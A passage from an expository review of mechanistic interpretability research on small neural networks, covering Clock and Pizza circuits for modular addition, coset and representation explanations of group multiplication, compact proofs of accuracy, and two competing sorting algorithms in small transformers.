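McCracken and colleagues call their general procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The network uses a few frequencies, chosen more or less at random. For each frequency, it has neurons with different offset angles, and each neuron fires mainly when the answer lies in a particular approximate coset. The output matrix adds up the neurons' contributions, and the correct answer gets the highest total because it lies in the approximate cosets of all the active neurons.

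### Why a few frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies are enough. They model the logit of *c* as the sum of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) over *m* randomly chosen frequencies, so the correct answer scores *m*. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δ*m*, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) ÷ (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. Suppose *n* is 59 and we want a 90 per cent chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score, so ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. The top line is 8.155 + 3.219 = 11.374, and the bottom line is 3.447 − 1 = 2.447. The bound is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. Doubling the modulus raises the bound by only about 0.57.

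Networks can work with fewer frequencies if those frequencies happen to complement each other. For modulus 113, the same calculation gives six, while Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight in their networks. The proof also uses the Clock's formula for the logits, without the Pizza's extra factor, so it doesn't account for the input pairs on which a Pizza is weak.

In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports nearly identical growth for the two attention settings. The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which receive each possible number as a separate on-off input. These learned every available frequency, of which there are 29 for modulus 59. Adding an embedding or another layer sharply reduced the number,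 and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### What a shared template shows

The template fits so many networks partly because it leaves many details unspecified. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard procedure for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. They write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features the template needs. The definition of its central term, the approximate coset, is also loose. It allows *k*₁ and *k*₂ to be as large as *n*, at which point an approximate coset contains every number. In a less extreme case, a plain cosine wave is positive on about half the circle.

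The template does rule out a network that has memorised a table of sums, and the MLPs that learn every frequency exceed its limit on the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues also found that networks trained with modulus 66 tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as one would expect if cosets matter. However, the Clock and the Pizza differ in how they get from two circles, one for each input, to a single circle for the sum, and none of this evidence bears on that step. A network using either formula would satisfy the template.

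### Discs and tori

The geometry paper examines this step directly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group together all the neurons with the same frequency and ask what shape their values form as *a* and *b* vary. The answer depends on the offset angles. Each wave splits into two parts,

cos(*wa* + φ) = cos φ · cos *wa* − sin φ · sin *wa*,

and the wave in *b* splits the same way. If the two offsets in each neuron match, every neuron in the group is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are the coordinates of the midpoint, multiplied by two. All the input pairs together fill a disc, which is the starting point of the Pizza.

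If the offsets are independent, the neurons depend on four quantities: cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*. These keep the position of *a* on its circle separate from the position of *b*. Two independent circles make a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines flattens the torus into the disc, which loses some information. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus, but both land at the centre of the disc.

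The offsets also determine whether the logits depend on *a*−*b*. Another way to write a simple neuron's value is

2 cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2 + (φ₁−φ₂)/2) · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + (φ₁+φ₂)/2).

When the offsets match, the first cosine is the same for every neuron, so all of them are weak on the same pairs, whereas neurons with different offsets are weak on different pairs. With enough neurons and independent, evenly spread offsets, the weak spots average out and the total becomes proportional to cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This is the Clock's formula, so a network can have a Clock's logits without using the Clock algorithm or multiplying anything in its attention heads.

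### What trained networks contain

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures on addition modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with normal attention. The other two had no attention. MLP-Add adds the embeddings of the two numbers, and MLP-Concat places them side by side. The neurons in MLP-Add receive only the sum of the embeddings, so any circle in the embeddings has to become a disc. Constant attention has almost the same effect, so the transformer with normal attention is the important test.

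For one frequency in each network, they looked for the directions in which the neurons' values varied most. In MLP-Add and both transformers, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, as expected for a disc. In MLP-Concat, four directions accounted for about 25 per cent each, as expected for a torus. Zhong and colleagues had trained and published both transformers, one as an example of the Pizza and the other of the Clock. The disc in the published Clock network is probably the strongest evidence in the paper.

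To study more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded the pair of inputs that activated each neuron most. A neuron with matching offsets responds most strongly when *a* = *b*. They compared the resulting distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. The distance between the two attention settings was 0.0237 in a figure caption but 0.0338 in an appendix table, and MLP-Add was about 0.1 from either. The sample size is also unclear, because the main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, while two appendices give 703 for each, or 2,812 in total. The larger number is probably right because the appendices are more specific.

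But this method could not have identified a Clock, because it assumes every neuron is simple. A neuron with a wave in *a*+*b* responds equally to every pair with the same sum. The method would pick one of those pairs and could record the neuron as simple with mismatched offsets.

The paper's other tool is Betti numbers, which come from topology and count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated them for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. The first layer mostly contained discs in MLP-Add and both transformers, and tori in MLP-Concat. Later layers contained discs or circles, with fewer discs under normal attention than under constant attention. Some of the discs in the logits were errors, because the software has trouble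 detecting small holes.

Betti numbers also cannot show whether the logits depend on *a*−*b*. In an ideal Clock, the logits for one frequency form a circle. In a Pizza, they spread into a ring because the extra factor, which depends on *a*−*b*, pulls some pairs towards the centre. A circle and a ring both have one piece and one loop, so their Betti numbers are the same.

### The two older metrics

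In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply the two metrics from 2023, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, to the same four architectures. They calculate gradient symmetricity over every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* instead of a random sample. The table gives the distances between architectures, again using maximum mean discrepancy. The columns use different data, so distances can only be compared within a column.

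| Architectures compared | Inputs that activate neurons most | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and normal attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and normal attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Concat and normal attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

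The two transformers are the closest pair in every column, and some networks with normal attention score the same as networks with constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics". This seems inconsistent with their distance of 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which their table labels a very strong difference. The same appendix describes both transformers as far from vector addition, but the main text describes them and MLP-Add as nearly the same.

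The overlap is also weaker evidence against the 2023 paper than it looks. Zhong and colleagues sorted networks by their scores on the metrics, and reported a network with normal attention that was clearly a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues instead treat all networks with normal attention as Clocks. If some of those networks are Pizzas, their scores should overlap with those of constant-attention networks. The two settings also had different learning rates and weight decays, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

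Their objection to the metrics is more convincing. MLP-Concat has low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, as a Clock does, but it lacks the attention that a Clock uses to multiply. They argue that the metrics detect neurons with mismatched offsets. High distance irrelevance is therefore weak evidence for a Clock, though low distance irrelevance is still good evidence for a Pizza.

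### Whether the Clock occurs in practice

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the Clock's circle cannot appear in the first layer if all the neurons there are simple and their offsets have certain symmetries. A simple neuron has no wave in *a*+*b*, so the assumption already excludes the Clock, and the claim about real networks depends on how well the assumption fits them. The assumption fits the first layer well, which is good evidence that attention rarely finishes adding the angles before the MLP begins. With normal attention, though, a few neurons combined the simple waves with a wave in *a*+*b* at the same frequency, and the researchers conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linear layer.

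The 2023 evidence concerns the network's output. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles in Model B, their standard transformer, the correct answer's logit did not depend on *a*−*b*. A disc followed by ReLU neurons should produce that dependence, so something else must have removed it. The few neurons with waves in *a*+*b* might be responsible. Doubled frequencies can also hide the dependence, as they did in the Pizza network that Yip and colleagues studied. The geometry paper's disc does not show which explanation is correct.

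In the workshop paper *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues call Clock and Pizza circuits "topologically and geometrically equivalent". The longer paper argues that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes. That map takes the positions of *a* and *b* on their circles to the position of *a*+*b*, which is modular addition expressed in coordinates. Any accurate network with circular embeddings, including an ideal Clock, has to compute it in some form. In Marr's terms, the map is the function these networks compute rather than the algorithm they use.

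The account can still help predict a network's behaviour. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) used it to predict which small changes to the embeddings would cause wrong answers, and experiments confirmed that efficient attacks target the frequencies the network uses.

Clock networks look more like Pizza networks than the 2023 paper suggested. They share most of the first layer. The remaining differences are in the gradients, the dependence on *a*−*b* and a minority of neurons, and they look more like differences of degree than a clean split. However, Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by a factor in the logits, and the new results do not show that the two are one algorithm at that level of description.

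### How offset angles align in training

Research on training helps explain where the discs and tori come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that uses the same weights for *a* and *b*. It replaces ReLU with squaring and starts from very small weights to make the mathematics manageable.

Each neuron begins with a random mixture of frequencies. For each frequency, let *D* be twice the input offset minus the output offset. The waves grow at a rate proportional to cos *D*, while *D* moves towards zero. Better alignment makes the waves grow faster, and larger waves align faster, so one frequency comes to dominate the neuron. The dominant frequency is usually one that started with large waves and a small *D*. At the end the output offset is twice the input offset, as Yip and colleagues had measured.

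Sharing weights forces the offsets for *a* and *b* to match, so these networks have a version of the Pizza's factor, cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2). He and colleagues prove that if the network uses all frequencies equally, this factor creates two false peaks in the logits, at 2*a* and 2*b*, each half as high as the peak at the correct answer. For 10 + 3 with modulus 23, the false peaks are at 20 and 6. They also trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance, with *x* or *x*³. This supports the earlier finding that ReLU matters to the Pizza because it can supply an absolute value.

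*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives *a* and *b* separate weights. In its theory, the output offset approaches the sum of the two input offsets, but the difference between the input offsets is unconstrained. Training can therefore produce accurate networks whose input offsets differ. This fits the experiments on MLPs, where adding the embeddings gave discs and concatenating them gave tori.

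Neither theory applies to every neuron. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a lone ReLU neuron trained without weight decay from random initial weights has a positive probability of switching off permanently or memorising a single sum, with its weights spread equally over all the frequencies. A single neuron can't learn modular addition, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on wide networks, but it shows that the task alone doesn't make a neuron settle on one frequency.

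### Changing the learning rule

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, asked whether the learning rule affects the algorithm or only its implementation. A learning rule combines a method for working out each neuron's share of the error with an optimiser that uses the result to change the weights. They trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, with the inputs concatenated.

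Researchers first had to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, and found that the usual measure of fit could not do so. The Clock formula explained 81 per cent of the variance in artificial logits made with the Pizza formula, and the Pizza formula explained the same share in artificial Clock logits. This figure follows from the extra factor in the Pizza formula, |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|. The factor's average is 2/π and the average of its square is ½, so the shared variance is (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or about 0.81.

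Two other measures did separate them. Adding the Pizza formula to a fit that already contained the Clock formula raised the explained variance by 0.19 for the artificial Pizza, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks. Distance irrelevance in the trained networks was above 0.97. Sager and colleagues conclude that none of the learning rules that led to generalisation produced the Pizza.

That does not make the networks Clocks in the 2023 sense. They had no attention, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already found high distance irrelevance in MLPs with side-by-side inputs. The Clock formula explained 57 per cent of the variance in the logits under standard training, and between 42 and 90 per cent across the rules. Most of the remaining variance differed between seeds, so there was little sign of a second common algorithm.

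The learning rule did change how many neurons the networks used. Sager and colleagues measured this with

effective number of neurons = (sum of *s*)² ÷ (sum of *s*²),

where *s* is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. If all 256 neurons are equal the result is 256, and if only one has any outgoing weight it is 1. Standard training with Adam, a common optimiser, gave about 154. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received an equally large one, the number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The spread-out networks tolerated random deletion of neurons better, but took 1,540 passes through the data to relearn the task as subtraction, against 640 for the standard networks.

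The change also affected the results of a common method for finding circuits, removing neurons for as long as accuracy holds up. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, removing neurons one at a time until accuracy reached 95 per cent left 33 to 98 neurons after standard training and 138 to 229 after training with equalised gradients. A researcher who compared only circuit sizes could easily mistake two implementations of one algorithm for two algorithms.

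## Two explanations of networks that multiply in groups

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which a network learns to combine two elements of a mathematical group. Two teams trained the same small architecture on the same group but reached different conclusions about the algorithm the networks learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the networks multiply matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found almost no sign of matrix multiplication and concluded that the networks sort the elements into sets. Later work showed that the teams had described two aspects of one mechanism.

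### Groups, permutations and cosets

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, so that (*ab*)*c* = *a*(*bc*). One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The ways of rearranging a row of cards, called permutations, also form a group. S₃, the group for three cards, has 6 elements, and S₅ has 120.

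We can name each permutation of three cards by the row it makes from ABC. BAC swaps the cards in the first two places, and CBA swaps the cards in the outer two. The product *ab* means doing *b* first and then *a*. So BAC · CBA swaps the outer cards, giving CBA, and then swaps the cards in the first two places, giving BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so order matters, unlike in addition.

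A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, ABC and BAC, the permutations that leave card C in third place, form a subgroup. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element of the group gives a coset. Multiplying this subgroup by CBA on the left gives the left coset containing CBA and CAB, the permutations that put card C first. Multiplying by CBA on the right gives the right coset containing CBA and BCA, the permutations that put card A third. The left cosets sort permutations by where card C goes, and the right cosets sort them by which card ends up third.

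A representation gives each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. One representation of S₃ uses matrices that rearrange a list of three numbers:

| BAC | CBA | BAC · CBA = BCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, from top left to bottom right. Here it equals the number of cards that stay in place, which is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for BCA or CAB.

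All six matrices leave a list of three equal numbers unchanged. Taking out this part leaves 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, with one corner for each card. This smaller representation, called the standard representation, is irreducible, meaning it cannot be split further. For S₅, its matrices are 4×4. Another irreducible representation, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, one of which is useless here because it assigns 1 to every element.

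### The representation algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues generalised the Clock to any finite group. Their algorithm has three steps, where ρ(*a*) is the matrix for *a*.

1. The embeddings convert the inputs *a* and *b* into ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. The output matrix gives each possible answer *c* the logit tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)) = tr ρ(*abc*⁻¹), where tr is the trace and *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*.

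If *c* is correct, *abc*⁻¹ is the identity, whose matrix has the largest trace. For BAC · CBA, the 3×3 matrices give the correct answer, BCA, a logit of 3, the three swaps 1 each, and the other two permutations 0. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a separate representation, and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), twice the Clock's formula.

The main network had a separate embedding for each input, 128 ReLU neurons and an output matrix, but no attention. It trained on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs in S₅. The tests largely followed Nanda and colleagues' tests of the Clock. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible directions, matching the 16 entries of a 4×4 matrix plus one for the sign. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(*ab*) from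 the activations almost perfectly. Removing the standard representation's ρ(*ab*) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing, while removing ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) at the same stage did no harm.

The evidence was weakest for the second step. ReLU neurons can multiply two signs *s* and *t* using |*s*+*t*| − |*s*−*t*| = 2*st*, and the paper found neurons that do this. It did not show how the other neurons multiply 4×4 matrices. In those neurons, ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, compared with 76.7 per cent for ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) together.

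Networks trained from different seeds learned different representations. Across 50 seeds on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues also trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. For addition modulo 113, the MLPs learned 10 to 15 frequencies and the transformers three or four. The researchers took these results as evidence against the strong form of the universality hypothesis but as support for the weak form, since every network seemed to use the same algorithm.

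### Coset circuits

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ with the same architecture. When they plotted what one neuron received from the left input, they saw only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup. They then scored every neuron against every subgroup with

coset concentration = (sum of the variances within each coset) ÷ (overall variance).

The score is 0 if the neuron's input is constant on each coset. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, so the researchers could test every one. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below one millionth.

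A three-card version of their main example shows how such neurons help. Suppose a neuron has to detect whether card C comes first in the product *ab*. Permutation *b* moves C to some place, and *a* then fills the first place from some place. C comes first only if these are the same place. The neuron therefore receives one number from each input:

| Place | From *a*, if it fills the first place from here | From *b*, if it moves C here |
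|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 |

The numbers sum to 0 only when the places match. In BAC · CBA, *a* moves the card in place 2 to place 1, which gives 0, and *b* moves C to place 1, which gives −2. The total is −2, so C does not come first. ReLU turns −2 into 0, the same output as a match, so the network also needs a neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron fires, the output matrix favours answers in which C is not first. With neurons for every card and every place, the correct answer is the only one that no neuron counts against.

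The networks also used other subgroups, including the subgroup of even permutations. Removing every neuron with a coset concentration of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Accuracy in the other two fell to 99 and 98 per cent.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the representation algorithm fits coset circuits equally well, and said they could not reproduce the rest. They found no stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign. They also pointed out that the representation algorithm does not predict neurons that are constant on cosets. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero between neurons for closely related subgroups, which often share a representation.

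### Why both accounts passed their tests

The fit to the traces could not show which of the two accounts was right. In the card example, the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹) is the number of places where *ab* and *c* have the same card. For BCA and CBA it is 1, because both have A in third place. A network that checked cards and places one at a time could therefore produce logits that track the traces without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and the number of cosets that *ab* and *c* share.

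Chughtai and colleagues had also seen signs of cosets. In an appendix, they plotted the embeddings and found clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They were unsure whether this meant anything, because the subgroup changed from run to run and the plotting method is partly random.

The coset account had a similar problem. Stander and colleagues had tested it by changing the networks in ways that should help or harm a coset circuit. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. The group could have the approximate cosets described in the previous section, but Stander and colleagues' account needs exact ones. The table shows average accuracy over 128 runs for each group.

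| Change to the network | S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left one only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

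Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Stander and colleagues had considered it especially telling that taking the absolute value reduced the loss, but this also reduced the loss modulo 53. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly.

### How the two accounts fit together

Wu and colleagues trained 100 more networks on S₅ and examined which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. They found circuits of the form

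logit of *c* = −Σ **u**ᵀρ(*c*)**v** · ReLU[**u**ᵀρ(*a*)**d** − **d**ᵀρ(*b*)**v**],

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors **u** and **v** from a small set, and **d** is a fixed direction. The matrices of the representation ρ only rearrange the vectors in the set, which the paper calls a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S₃, the vectors can be the corners of the triangle. For S₅ they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

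Each term in the sum is a neuron like the one in the card example, with vector **v** corresponding to a card and **u** to a place. The two quantities inside the ReLU measure how far two corners lie along **d**, which is where numbers such as 2, 0 and −2 come from. These quantities cancel when *ab* moves card **v** to place **u**. If the neuron fires, its output weight lowers the scores of the answers that make this move. The neuron is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, and uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when both conditions hold.

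Both earlier accounts left out how the neurons work together. If every neuron in a circuit uses the same **d**, the correct answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs. For three cards, with the values 2, 0 and −2, the correct answer loses nothing, while the wrong answers lose 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. The Pizza, by contrast, is weak on some pairs.

All swaps have the same trace, but one swap loses 4 while the other two lose 2, so these logits are not exactly traces. The trace of the standard representation explains 80 per cent of their variance. A similar mismatch may account for part of the 15 per cent that the representation algorithm left unexplained, which Chughtai and colleagues attributed to ReLU neurons multiplying imperfectly.

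The new account also helps explain which representations networks trained with different seeds learned. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, and were surprised that the standard representation was more common than another with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in its set, so a larger set requires more neurons.

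| Representation of S₅ | Size of matrices | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons needed | Learned across 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4×4 | 5 | 25 | Often |
| First five-dimensional | 5×5 | 6 | 36 | Less often |
| Standard times sign | 4×4 | 10 | 100 | Less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 5×5 | 12 | 144 | Less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6×6 | 20 | 400 | Never |

The explanation does not fully account for the networks that learned the second five-dimensional representation. The networks had only 128 neurons, which is too few to form a complete circuit for it.

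### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the two explanations using compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried it on small attention-only transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A false explanation may lower this guarantee but can never raise it above the true accuracy.

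Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee of its accuracy without any explanation, but it is slow. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time. The steps of the program can be written out as a formal proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can test both the accuracy and the simplicity of explanations found in any other way.

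Wu and colleagues' verifier works in four steps.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the correct answer's lead in that network. One pair of inputs is enough, because the lead is the same for every pair.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get these right.

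The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying every input took 2.20 seconds. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. A verifier based on the coset account could only guarantee an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network. The coset account does not specify which values the neurons should give to each coset, so this verifier had to assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the representation algorithm either.

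The average guarantee from the new account was 50.4 per cent, because most networks scored close to either 100 or 0. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit their explanation (not the same 45 that had high guarantees). The average for the 55 that did fit was 91.7 per cent. In some of the 45 that did not fit, **d** varied between neurons. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and may approximate the full sum as the Pizza's neurons approximate an integral. The account also failed for 48 per cent of networks trained on S₄ and 78 per cent of those trained on A₅, the even permutations of five cards. The 2023 disagreement was mostly about explanations, but the networks do seem to differ in how they complete the circuit.

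A low guarantee does not refute an explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how the informal account was turned into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have been too pessimistic. The running times also exclude the time spent finding the vectors, a step so unreliable that the researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the best result. Larger networks pose a further problem, according to Gross and colleagues, because small errors with no clear structure add up from one step of a proof to the next.

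### What training theory supports

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues derive some of these findings from the training process. They extend their earlier analysis of modular addition to all finite groups. They again replace ReLU with squaring, and they train the network on every pair of elements. Starting from random weights, each neuron settles with probability one on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different).

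Within that representation, three matrices describe the neuron: *A* for the left input, *B* for the right input and *C* for the output. He and colleagues prove that each matrix ends up with rank one, meaning that two vectors are enough to build it, and that

*C* = λ*BA*, with λ > 0.

Wu and colleagues had measured both patterns in their ReLU networks, so the theorem supports their description of individual neurons. It also supports Chughtai and colleagues' finding that each neuron specialises in one representation, but it does not show that the network multiplies ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) as a separate step. The theorem gives less support to coset circuits, because a rank-one neuron is constant on cosets only if its vectors come from a suitable set, which the theorem does not guarantee.

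For groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, the theory also implies that each neuron is equally likely to settle on any of the useful representations. For addition modulo 113, 128 neurons would then cover about 50 of the 56 frequencies, whereas Chughtai and colleagues' MLPs learned 10 to 15. The difference may arise because He and colleagues' network, like the MLPs that learned every frequency in McCracken and colleagues' experiments, has no separate embedding layer.

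## Sorting with one attention layer or two

Researchers can test a modular addition network on every possible sum, and networks with different algorithms can all score 100 per cent. There are far too many lists of numbers to test a sorting network on all of them. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers that all sorted 16 numbers correctly. On longer lists, some failed and others stayed almost perfect, depending on whether they used their second attention layer.

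An earlier experiment had already turned up two sorting algorithms. In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained transformers with one attention head and no MLP to sort up to ten small integers. Some networks wrote the sorted list one number at a time. If the numbers were all different, these networks looked for numbers larger than the last one written and chose the smallest. Other networks, in which every position could attend to every other, worked out each place in the sorted list directly. For place *k*, counting from 0, the logit of *x* followed

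(*k* + ½)*x* + Σ min(0, *aᵢ* − *x*),

where the *aᵢ* are the numbers in the list. For the list 3, 10 and *k* = 1, this gives 4.5 for 3, 8 for 10 and 7.5 for both 9 and 11, so the peak is at 10, the second number. In that experiment the format of the task decided the algorithm. In the 2026 study, networks with the same format and the same training data still differed.

### Removing the second attention layer

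The input in the 2026 study is 16 different whole numbers in random order, followed by a separator. The numbers range from 1 to the vocabulary size, often 256. For example, given 8, 3, 5 and the separator, the network should write 3, 5, 8. At each step, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote.

Each network had two layers, with one attention head and one MLP per layer. Gatmiry and colleagues left out positional encoding, the information about each token's position that transformers normally add to the embeddings. They argue that a network that relies on absolute positions cannot handle positions that were absent from its training data.

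The networks had two attention layers, though one is enough for this task. The researchers trained them from different initial weights, with the same data in the same order, and then removed the second attention layer while keeping the MLP that follows it. Some networks still sorted every list, while the accuracy of others fell to almost zero, and few networks were in between. Removing the first attention layer reduced every network's accuracy to zero.

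Gatmiry and colleagues call the surviving networks single-stage and the others two-stage. Two-stage networks stayed almost perfect up to the longest possible list, which contains every number in the vocabulary, while single-stage networks got worse as the lists grew. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had found a similar split among networks trained with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits. At many network sizes, the seeds formed two clusters, one good at adding 40-digit numbers and one bad.

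### The single-stage solution

At each step, a single-stage network starts from the number it has just written.

1. The first attention layer scores the numbers in the list. The correct next number usually gets the most attention, and somewhat larger numbers get some too.
2. The head blends information about these numbers, which Gatmiry and colleagues call the candidate set.
3. The two MLPs and the output matrix pick the correct number out of the blend.

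The third step is a hypothesis. The evidence is that the network still gives the right answer when its attention is strongest on a wrong number, so something later must correct the mistake.

Picking out the correct number should be harder when the numbers are close together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the attention score falls by 0.2 for every unit above the current number. One list has 16 numbers spaced 15 apart (10, 25, 40 and so on), and another runs from 101 to 116. Each number's share of attention is proportional to the exponential of its score. Once the network has written the smallest number, it divides its attention among the other 15 as follows.

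| List | Correct next number | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of 15 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Gaps of 1 | 19% | 16% | 13% | 10% |

In the first list, the answer is nearly determined before the MLPs run. In the second, eight numbers each receive more than 4 per cent of the attention, and the MLPs have to extract the answer from a blend unlike those in their training data.

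A steeper slope would help, and Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) found in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* that the training data influence how steep it gets. They trained one-layer transformers with two heads and no MLP to sort lists, usually of ten numbers. The smaller the average gap in the training lists, the steeper the slope, and the product of the two stayed roughly constant over a tenfold range of gaps. Training seems to have increased the slope only until it was steep enough for a typical gap.

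The roles of the two heads also depended on how much the gaps varied. Among training sets with similar average gaps, those with the most uniform gaps left one head almost inactive. With more variation, one head copied numbers to the output while the other partly suppressed the copying. With the most variation, the heads handled separate ranges of numbers.

### Why the failures do not show in training

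When a list contains *K* numbers drawn from a vocabulary of *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(*N* + 1) ÷ (*K* + 1).

With a vocabulary of 256, the average gap is about 15 for lists of 16 numbers and about 2 for lists of 128. A list of 256 numbers has to contain the whole vocabulary, so every gap is 1.

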